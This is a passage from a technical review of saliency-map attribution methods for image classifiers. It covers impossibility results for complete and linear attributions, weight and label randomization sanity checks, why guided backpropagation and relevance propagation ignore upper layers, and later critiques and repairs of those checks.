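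*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues more firmly that zero is almost always the wrong baseline for images and that a blurred or average image is better. The average ImageNet image is a uniform grey, though, so it would hide grey objects just as a black baseline hides dark ones. It seems safer to make the map at least twice, once with a black baseline and once with a white one, and to distrust any conclusion that depends on which was used. The baseline also affects whether a map stays the same when all the pixel values are shifted.

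### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that complete and linear methods can be no better than guessing at this. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values. Bilodeau did the work during an internship at Google Brain, and Been Kim was a co-author.

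Two models can have the same attribution but respond differently to a small change in the input. Say each model has one feature, x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A's score equals x. Model B's score rises from 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and is falling again when it reaches 1 at x = 1. Both scores go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both models. The models therefore can't be distinguished by their attributions, even though raising x slightly above 1 increases model A's score and reduces model B's.

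In the general theorem, a user picks one feature and a range around its current value. Using only the attributions, the user tries to decide between two ways the model might behave in that range, such as the score rising or falling with the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the rate of correct detections guaranteed across all models is never higher than the worst-case rate of false alarms, so the user can't count on doing better than a coin flip.

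Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range in question, as a black image does for a bright pixel. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it, a condition that ReLU networks of modest size meet. The theorem requires a narrower form of linearity than the 2017 paper. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must receive the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole score. Much as in the example of A and B, the proof keeps the behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function further away to give the attribution any desired value.

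A feature can have a positive attribution even if increasing it would not raise the score, and a zero attribution even if the model uses it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results. Someone makes the same inference if they conclude that a model ignores the watermark on an X-ray because the attribution map is dark there.

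The theorem concerns the worst case over all the models in a class, so attribution methods might do better on trained networks. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. They used each method to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature, then checked the answers by varying the feature directly. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the input) did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets. Every method was close to chance on images.

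The image experiments are weaker evidence about saliency maps than this suggests, because they treated each pixel as a separate feature and sampled ten pixels at a time, while a person reading a map looks at whole regions. The theorem also applies to groups of features, so looking at regions doesn't guarantee a better answer, but the experiments don't show how often it would help in practice.

The theorem also leaves some reliable ways to find out what a model would do. Most attribution methods give the right answer for a linear model. For any model with a gradient at the input, the gradient correctly shows whether the score responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, the user can change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in one feature can move the output by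 1%. With n random trials, the chance of detecting such a response is at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92% for five trials, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and a watermark of ten pixels takes about 20,000 for a detection rate above 90%. But testing what happens when a particular patch of background replaces a particular watermark takes only two runs, one with the watermark and one without.

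*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for much simpler functions, where a single group of correlated features is enough to make separate scores for each feature fail. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair). The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can depend on different features. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually correlated, so both results are relevant to saliency maps.

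### Comparing methods by their assumptions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* compares 27 methods against nine axioms. Integrated gradients satisfies seven of them and the plain gradient only three. But the number of axioms a method satisfies is a poor guide to its usefulness. The gradient fails the completeness axiom, yet Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it can be used to answer a question about small changes where methods that are both complete and linear cannot.

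Some entries in the comparison also depend on the type of model. It lists integrated gradients as continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the input cannot make the attributions jump. That is true of smooth models, but not of min(x₁, x₂), which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are 1 and 0 at the input (1, 1.01) but 0 and 0.99 at (1, 0.99), so nearly all the credit moves from one feature to the other even though the score changes by only 0.01. The comparison also lists a variant that adapts its route to the network as lacking symmetry, but *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) includes a proof that symmetry holds whenever the two features stay equal along the entire route.

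The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does not prove that attribution methods must disagree with one another, though the taxonomy also cites it for that claim. Two complete and linear methods could agree on every model and still leave the user to guess what the model would do.

Its most practical part is a list of ten things to report with any attribution, including the exact output being explained, the baseline, the path and number of steps, any clipping or smoothing of the picture, and the result of a randomization test. If the killer whale map came with these details, a reader would know the baseline was black and would not conclude that the network had ignored the black parts of the whale.

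## Randomizing the weights and the labels

Completeness ties the sum of the attributions to the network's score, but a person looking at a saliency map sees a pattern, which might stay the same even after the network has lost everything it learned. Adebayo and colleagues looked for this with two tests based on a method from statistics, comparing a real result with one from a deliberately scrambled version of the experiment. The weight randomization test scrambles the network's weights, and the label randomization test scrambles the labels it learns from.

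### Randomizing the weights

Someone with a trained network, a method for making maps and a set of test images can run the weight test as follows.

1. Make a map for each test image and record which category it explains.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one that produces the logits, with random numbers. Make new maps for the same images and categories.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well and make the maps again. Continue to the bottom, until no trained weights are left.
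4. Compare each new map with the original map of the same image.

Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else, to find out which layers a map depends on. Wang and colleagues describe a variant that shuffles a layer's trained weights instead of drawing new ones.

The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues randomized its blocks of layers in 17 steps, replacing all the filter weights, biases and normalization settings in each block. They also trained two kinds of small network, one convolutional and one fully connected (each neuron receives every output of the layer below). They trained these on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. On MNIST, the networks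 were 99.2% and 98.7% accurate. They drew the random weights from a normal distribution with its extremes cut off, and uniformly distributed weights gave the same results.

Researchers still use these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both to networks that locate objects in images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the top-down weight test to a transformer, a newer type of network that has replaced convolutional networks for many tasks.

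### Measuring how alike two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two of these are versions of rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. If dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's ranks in the two maps, and there are n pixels with no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation between two maps is 1 if they rank the parts of the image in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and close to 0 if the maps are unrelated. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) chose this measure in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a shorter forerunner of the main paper, because people use a map mainly to rank the parts of an image. They averaged it over 200 test images per dataset.

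The signed rank correlation ranks the attributions as they are, and the absolute version drops the minus signs first. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 4, −3, 2 and −1 with the trained network and 4, 3, −2 and −1 with the randomized one. The absolute rank correlation is 1, because the sizes are in the same order, but the signed one is 0.2. The two maps would look identical on a display that shows only the size of each attribution as brightness, even though two of the four pixels have switched between counting for the category and against it.

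The third measure, the structural similarity index or SSIM, compares small patches of the two maps, here 5 pixels wide. For patches p and q,

SSIM(p, q) = (2μₚμ_q + c₁)(2σₚ_q + c₂) / ((μₚ² + μ_q² + c₁)(σₚ² + σ_q² + c₂))

where μₚ and μ_q are the patches' means, σₚ² and σ_q² their variances, σₚ_q their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all patches is 1 for identical pictures.

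The last measure uses histograms of gradients. These gradients describe how the brightness of the map changes from one pixel to the next, and are unrelated to the network's gradients. The computer divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within a cell, and calculates the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two maps' records. Maps with similar outlines get a high score.

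Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise to find out how unrelated maps would score. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. The measures can still give different results for maps that are partly alike. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, for example, the maps before and after randomization scored higher on Pearson correlation than on rank correlation.

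### Which maps changed

Gradient maps changed when the weights were randomized. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Grad-CAM maps changed too, and Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. But SSIM doesn't support that verdict for Grad-CAM, because its scores on Inception v3 were among the highest, close to those of the methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, which can look alike patch by patch even when they highlight different places.

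Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In maps of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks had been randomized. The maps also strongly resembled the originals in absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the histogram measure, but their signed rank correlation dropped to zero as quickly as it did for plain gradients. They kept the bird's outline but lost the information about which pixels counted for or against "junco". Someone who looked only at brightness could easily mistake a randomized network's map for a working network's.

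Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight randomization test. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) reported that their maps did not change at all, however many layers were randomized. That claim was too strong, and one of the paper's reviewers had noticed a problem in one example. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so it must be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero. In the example, the Grad-CAM map was zero in the top left corner, but the Guided Grad-CAM map was not. It looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation map.

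Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the code had kept both kinds of map the same even when the early layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues corrected the paper in November 2020. According to the correction, guided backpropagation is insensitive to the weights of the higher layers, but randomizing the lower layers distorts its maps. When every weight is random, the map still looks a lot like the input image. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that their overall findings stood.

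The correction matters for anyone citing the result. The original paper showed guided backpropagation maps of a hand X-ray from two networks, one trained to estimate children's ages from their bones and one completely random, and the maps were virtually indistinguishable. This example predates the correction, so the bug may have exaggerated the match. The failure at the top of the network is secure, because Sixt and colleagues reproduced it with different code. That failure is serious on its own, since the top layer determines the network's output category.

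### Shuffling the labels

Training would never produce a network with randomized weights. The label test instead uses a network trained on randomized labels, so there was no meaningful relationship between images and labels for it to learn.

1. Train a network on the correct labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7, and train a second network of the same design on them.
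3. Continue until the second network gets more than 95% of the shuffled training labels right. Check that it does no better than guessing on test images.
4. Make maps for the same test images with both networks and compare them.

The second network can reach 95% only by memorizing the training images, because their content doesn't predict the labels. The high threshold ensures that its weights have moved far from their random starting values. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map looks the same whether the network was trained on these or on the correct diagnoses, it explains nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

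Adebayo and colleagues ran the shuffled-label test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so it provides no direct evidence about large photographs. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still gave positive attributions to most of a handwritten 0, which would look plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled. Integrated gradients and gradient times input again changed mainly in their signs. The shape of the digit remained clear, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

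The label test rests on weaker reasoning than the weight test. As another reviewer pointed out, the same features could help a network both memorize a picture and recognize the object in it. The strokes of a 0, for example, are useful for both. A network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels might therefore both have correct maps that highlight the strokes, so a resemblance between these maps is weaker evidence against the method than a resemblance to the map of a network with random weights.

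### When the image is a factor in the map

The outlines survive partly because gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both have the pixel's value as a factor. If the gradient is noise, the map is the photograph multiplied by noise.

Adebayo and colleagues tested the effect of multiplying a gradient by the input image without using a network. They took an ImageNet photograph, multiplied it pixel by pixel by each of two unrelated random vectors that stood in for gradients, and compared the products. The products resembled each other because the image dominated both.

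A calculation for a simple image shows how strong the effect can be. Half the image's pixels are black, with value 0, and the rest are equally bright. Multiplying the image by each of two unrelated sets of random gradients, with values as likely to be negative as positive, gives two products that are zero at the black pixels and nonzero at the bright ones. If the signs are ignored, every bright pixel therefore ranks above every black one in both products. With many pixels, and black pixels sharing a tied rank, the absolute rank correlation is about 0.86. The signed rank correlation is zero, because a bright pixel is equally likely to rank above or below the black ones. Adebayo and colleagues found this combination for integrated gradients and gradient times input. It is especially relevant to MNIST, whose images are mostly black.

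Their paper also works through a linear model, f(x) = w · x. With random weights, the gradient map is pure noise, while integrated gradients gives a noisy version of the image. The printed formula for integrated gradients contains a mistake:

printed: (x − x′) ⊙ w/2

correct: (x − x′) ⊙ w

The gradient of a linear model is w at every point on the line from the baseline x′ to the image x, but the printed integral multiplies it by the position α on the line, which halves every attribution. This violates completeness. In the two-pixel model with a score of 7 and a black baseline, the correct attributions are 2 and 5, but the printed formula gives 1 and 2.5, which add up to 3.5 instead of 7. The argument still holds because halving every attribution changes neither the ranking of the pixels nor the picture after scaling.

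### Edges without training

Some resemblance would remain even without the image as a factor, because a convolutional network responds to edges before it has learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that has one random 3-by-3 filter w. The network slides the filter over a grey image x, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Here w ∗ x is the filtered image. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the ReLU at position (i, j) is on and 0 if it is off. A pixel away from the border affects the nine positions around it, so its gradient is the sum of the filter weights at those positions whose ReLU is on:

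∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, with k and m from −1 to 1

In a uniform region, the nine ReLUs are either all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Near an edge, some can be on and others off, which gives a different gradient.

An untrained filter can produce a gradient map that marks an edge, even in a single row of pixels. Suppose the filter adds −1 times the left neighbour, 0.5 times the pixel itself and 1 times the right neighbour, and the row's brightness drops from 10 to 2. In both uniform parts, the filter's output is positive, so the gradient of the summed ReLU outputs is −1 + 0.5 + 1 = 0.5. At the two pixels on either side of the edge, the filter's outputs are −3 and −7, and the ReLU sets both to zero. The gradients across the edge are therefore 0.5, 1.5, 1, −1, −0.5, 0.5, and the map is flat except around the change in brightness.

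This filter misses an edge in the other direction, from 2 to 10, because all its ReLUs stay on. A real network has many filters, so some of the others are likely to detect it. The derivation also covers only one layer, and Adebayo and colleagues merely suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. An experiment cited in their earlier paper gives this some support. A simple classifier had an error rate of only 2% on MNIST when it used features from a convolutional network with random weights. The design of a network evidently preserves much of an image's structure, and a map that ignores the weights may still reveal something about that design.

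The 2018 paper also compares saliency maps with the output of an edge detector. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that most resembled this output, and they were also the least sensitive to randomization. Adebayo and colleagues also blacked out everything in a photograph except the edges and made the maps again. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same, which suggests that these methods mostly respond to edges.

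A map can look like the output of an edge detector and still be correct. Trained networks use edges, and the one-layer network above is a kind of edge detector, so a map that shows edges describes that network correctly. The evidence against guided backpropagation is that its maps hardly change when the weights of the upper layers are randomized.

### How guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

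Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image when the weights are random. Their theorem covers a network with one layer of convolutional filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, with every weight drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The guided backpropagation map for any category is close to the image, up to scale, if there are enough filters, whereas the ordinary gradient map is noise.

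The proof looks at one small patch y of the image and at the filters wᵢ that cover it. Each filter's ReLU is on only if wᵢ · y is positive, so the filters that remain all point roughly the same way as the patch. The map of the patch is a weighted sum of these filters:

guided backpropagation: Σᵢ ReLU(vᵢ) wᵢ, over filters with wᵢ · y > 0

ordinary gradient: Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢ, over the same filters

where vᵢ is the weight that connects filter i to the category's logit. Guided backpropagation drops the negative vᵢ, so it adds up filters that all lean towards the patch. Their sideways parts tend to cancel, leaving a multiple of y. In the ordinary gradient, vᵢ is as often negative as positive, and the parts that point towards the patch cancel as well.

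Suppose a patch of two pixels has values (3, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two are active. If both have a weight of 1, they add up to (2, 0), which is proportional to the patch. If their weights are 1 and −1, the ordinary gradient is (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch. Guided backpropagation would drop the second filter, whose weight is negative, and return (1, 1), so it needs many filters before the components perpendicular to the patch average out.

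The number of filters required depends mainly on the size of the patch. Nie and colleagues calculate that filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours need at most on the order of 1,000 for an error below 0.1. A fully connected network has to rebuild the entire image, which takes far more neurons. In their experiments, 70,000 neurons gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. The sharp maps therefore come from the combination of small filters and the removal of negative signals.

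Training changes the maps that guided backpropagation produces but does not make them depend on the category. In a trained VGG-16, the early filters respond to edges and ignore plain patches, so the method rebuilds only part of the image. Nie and colleagues found that the maps looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers at the top were trained or random, but became blurry when the first convolutional layer was random. This fits the corrected result from Adebayo and colleagues better than the original claim of no change.

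They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map barely changed, so it would not have helped an engineer understand the misclassification.

### Other methods that ignore the upper layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in several methods that Adebayo and colleagues had not tested in detail. They ran the weight test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs and used SSIM to compare the maps. Of the methods that replace the gradient with another rule for the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed. The others had SSIM scores close to 1 even after the researchers had randomized convolutional layers.

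Many of the failures come from rules that pass back only positive contributions. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, starts with the score of a category and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn. In one common version, each neuron j shares out its relevance rⱼ in proportion to the positive contributions z⁺ᵢⱼ that it received from each neuron i below:

rᵢ = Σⱼ (z⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ z⁺ₖⱼ) rⱼ

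Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix that produces the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top layer. Only the pattern's scale can differ, and normalizing the map for display removes that difference.

In a simple example, each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. All the relevance for "cat" starts on the left, and all the relevance for "dog" starts on the right. The split for "cat" is 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 to 0.48 after two, and 0.50016 to 0.49984 after five. The split for "dog" is the reverse, so after five layers no viewer could tell the two maps apart. Similarly, VGG-16's maps for the two categories were practically identical on a photograph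 with a Persian cat and a spaniel.

DeepLIFT avoids this because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as it works back through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed that feature, DeepLIFT's maps converged too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause of the convergence. Guided backpropagation ignores the upper layers for a different reason, given in the proof by Nie and colleagues. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM do not have the convergence problem, although they may have others.

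Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, tried to explain both kinds of failure with one theory. They show that guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and two related methods all make the map more like the input by removing negative terms. They also prove a version of the recovery theorem that covers all four methods and doesn't require normally distributed weights. Like the original, it concerns random networks with one hidden layer.

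Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show what information from the input the network uses, not how much each pixel matters. Under this more modest reading, the maps may be useful for some purposes, such as seeing which parts of an image the early layers discard. But they still don't explain why a network chose one category over another, since a random network's map also looks like the input.

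### What follows from failing or passing

Adebayo and colleagues use each test to look for invariances, which are changes to the model or data that don't alter the map. Whether an invariance disqualifies a method depends on the task. An engineer who wants to know why a network confuses huskies with wolves needs a map that depends on the trained weights, including those in the top layers. Guided backpropagation doesn't meet this requirement, so it is unsuitable for that task however good its maps look. The same failure might not matter to someone who only wants to study how a network's design responds to edges.

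Passing the tests shows only that the map depends on something the randomization changed. A program could seed a random-number generator with the network's weights and print the resulting noise as a map. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different picture, so the program would pass both tests without explaining anything. Binder et al. (2022) similarly object that uninformative noise easily scores well when randomization runs from the top layer down. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome for guided backpropagation depends on the task the network learned.

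## How to read a pass or a fail on the randomization tests

Few researchers dispute that a useful map should depend on the network's weights. But since 2018, researchers have disagreed about how to compare two maps, which images to use and how to randomize the network, because each of these choices can turn a fail into a pass.

### Signed numbers and unsigned pictures

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, a method they had helped to invent, against the forerunner of the main 2018 paper. The forerunner had compared the absolute values of attributions on handwritten digits and found a rank correlation of nearly 1 between the trained and the randomized network. When Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digits and kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

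Sundararajan and Taly traced the high absolute rank correlation mainly to black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and these pixels are zero in both maps, which alone would bring the correlation to about 0.98. When they left these pixels out, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the top layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4. The brightness of the remaining pixels explains this remaining correlation, since multiplying a digit by each of two unrelated random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424 between the results.

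They also objected to the pictures, which scale every map to the full range of brightness and so hide the sum of its attributions. As the weights became random, that sum fell almost to zero because the score for the original digit had collapsed. When positive and negative values were shown in separate colours, parts of an 8 visibly changed sign.

Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that integrated gradients can be trusted. They agreed that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, which is the best argument for the other side, because the bird in the full 2018 paper stayed visible after the signed correlation had fallen to zero. Adebayo and colleagues had also kept the signs when they computed SSIM and the histogram measure on ImageNet maps, so missing signs can't explain the resemblance they found with those measures. Integrated gradients therefore passes as a list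 of signed numbers but fails as a picture that shows only brightness, and which result matters depends on which of the two the user will look at.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, removed the image factor from integrated gradients and kept only the averaged gradients. On an Inception network, the gradient-only maps looked random once randomization reached the third layer from the top, while the ordinary integrated gradients maps still showed the object. The gradient-only maps' SSIM with the original map was almost half that of the ordinary version.

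Kokhlikyan and colleagues then ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. BERT turns each word into a list of numbers, and the attributions of those numbers are added up to give one score per word. Positive and negative values largely cancel in the sum, and a list of numbers has no outline that could survive. Both versions of integrated gradients changed completely, with a median cosine similarity near zero. Cosine similarity multiplies two maps value by value, adds up the products and divides by the maps' magnitudes. Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. Part of that difference may come from the measures, since they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, and rank correlation was close to zero for both images and text.

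### Pictures with only one thing in them

An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else. If a random network's map highlights the digit, it may look just like the correct map of a trained network, even when the method is working properly. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld describe this as confounding: the task determines both what the trained network learns and what is in the picture. They propose averaging the difference between the maps over several tasks:

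Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the map of image x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability that an image like x belongs to task t. The 2018 test includes only natural tasks, such as reading digits. Yona and Greenfeld designed three other tasks for which they knew roughly where a correct map should differ from a random network's map.

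- They deleted the bottom half of half the digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from damaged ones. On a whole digit, its guided backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to name.
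- They put two small photographs side by side, one from a group of five categories that included espresso and one from a group that included baboons. The correct label was always the category from the first group. After training to about 77% accuracy, the network's map was positive only on the espresso, while a random network's was positive on both photographs.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on all three tasks. Yona and Greenfeld show example pictures without similarity scores, but the differences they describe are large.

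These results show that guided backpropagation maps depend on something the network has learned. They don't show that the maps respond to the network's upper layers, because the networks compared in the digit tasks differ in every layer. The photograph of a cat and a dog that Selvaraju and colleagues used is a better test, because it contains two objects and the network's weights stay the same. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for both animals. Yona and Greenfeld are still right that similar maps of a single centred object are weak evidence against a method.

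A pass or fail depends on the network as well as the task, so it holds only for the kind of network tested. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* scored how much the maps of 15 street and household photographs changed under randomization. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on a detector called EfficientDet-D0 but only 1 on another, Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation removes negative signals at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so on that network the method reduces to the plain gradient.

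### Noise gets a good score

The weight test rewards maps that change, and noise always changes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved this for SSIM. Their theorem compares a patch A of the original map with the same patch B after randomization, for fixed means and a covariance that is not negative. The expected size of the SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and at that point it is at most

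c₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂)

A common value of c₂ for maps scaled from 0 to 1 is 0.0009. If both patches have a variance of 0.02, the limit is 0.0009/0.0409, or about 0.02. Two maps of random noise would get this nearly perfect score even though they explain nothing.

The formula also shows an error in the other direction, in which the tester's choice of scale can make unrelated maps look alike. For faint patches with a variance of 0.0002, the limit is 0.69, and two unrelated patches with equal means reach it. Repeated artefacts can have the same effect. On Faster R-CNN, the maps of the trained and the random network both contained a checkerboard pattern, and SSIM stayed high although the pattern had moved.

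Changing the measure does not remove the advantage of noise. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference. Two unrelated maps with means of zero, each scaled so that its squared values average 1, have a mean squared difference of 1 + 1 = 2. In the experiments, gradients and integrated gradients came close to 2, which made Binder and colleagues suspect that noise explained part of these methods' success.

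This is a good reason not to rank methods by their scores, but noise can't explain a fail, because it makes maps less alike and a method fails when its map barely changes. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomization affects the map at all. Even for that purpose, the tester should compare two maps from the same trained network, made from slightly different copies of the image. If those maps already differ, a low similarity after randomization is not evidence that the method depends on the weights.

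### What a random top layer leaves behind

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. They split the network into a lower part φ that keeps its trained weights and an upper part g that loses them:

f(x) = g(φ(x))

If φ does not depend on a pixel, neither does f, whatever g is. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a value near zero before and after g is randomized. In a VGG-16 network with random weights above layer 12, layer-wise relevance propagation still marked the outline of a fish but not the surface of the lake.

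Strong activations tend to survive as well. Suppose one group of activations in a layer is at least K times as large as another, and the next layer has random weights centred on zero. When the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group matches or exceeds it is at most

1/2 − (1/π) arctan(K √(n_L / n_S))

where n_L and n_S are the numbers of activations in the large and the small group. For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%. With four times as many small activations, it is about 6%. The theorem covers a single neuron, but it fits the persistent outlines that Binder and colleagues saw in whole networks.

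Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Randomizing one late layer of a ResNet-34 left many of its 1,000 logits close to their old values, because most of the signal had bypassed the random weights. The saliency map barely changed, as an accurate map should in this case.

Binder and colleagues began this work because two kinds of test disagreed. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they blurred the patches that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, report a similar order on VGG-16. On a test that alters the highest-ranked pixels, where a higher score is better, guided backpropagation scored 2.302 and integrated gradients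 1.851. But they chose the best layer for guided backpropagation and not for integrated gradients. A random map also beat integrated gradients on a related deletion measure, which is a reason for caution about such rankings.

Guided backpropagation's good result on the blurring test doesn't cancel its failure on the randomization test at the upper layers. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a map that marks the object's informative edges will find patches that matter to the network, even if the map would be the same for any other category. But Binder and colleagues' argument means that partial resemblance after partial randomization doesn't prove failure, and nobody has worked out how much resemblance a faithful map should keep.

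### Two repairs

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two changes to the weight test, and Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested them more fully. The smooth version deals with noise by making maps of 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, and comparing the averages:

q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ , (1/N) Σᵢ êᵢ )

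where eᵢ and êᵢ are the maps of copy i before and after randomization and ρ is a measure of similarity. Hedström and colleagues also randomized from the bottom layer up, so that no trained lower layers could feed the random ones.

The maps from gradient methods became more alike, as Binder and colleagues' theory predicts, while guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise that averaging can remove seems to account for only a small part of the original differences.

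The efficient version needs only two maps, one from the trained network and one after every layer is random. It measures how much more complex the second map is:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e), with ξ(e) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The tester sorts the map's values into bins, and pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. If the trained network's map has 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of three others, ξ is 0.94. If the random network's map spreads its pixels evenly across the four bins, ξ is 1.39 and q is 0.47. A faithful method should have a positive q, because a random network's map should contain less information.

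The efficient version avoids the problems of SSIM, but it ignores where the pixels are. If the highlighted area moved from the bird to the sky and the map kept the same mix of values, the score would be zero, meaning no change. The efficient version also reverses some of the earlier rankings, putting guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. No method scored best on every network and dataset. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one form of relevance propagation scored slightly below a random map.

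Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by making small and large changes to images and networks. A reliable test's scores and rankings should stay the same after small changes and shift after large ones. In each of 16 comparisons, one of the repaired tests had the highest reliability. On a scale from 0 to 1, the efficient version ranged from 0.548 to 0.740 and the original from 0.523 to 0.691. Some of the margins were tiny, such as 0.651 against 0.650. The repairs are improvements, but neither repaired test is reliable enough to use for choosing a method. Every method's explanations changed to some extent when the weights were random, so all the methods passed under the weakest reading of the test.

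### How researchers run the test now

Many researchers still use the top-down test in nearly its 2018 form. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) resets the layers of a ResNet-18 one after another and shows that the rank correlation with the original map falls. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* takes the low similarity between its maps to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, since maps of random noise would also have low similarity.

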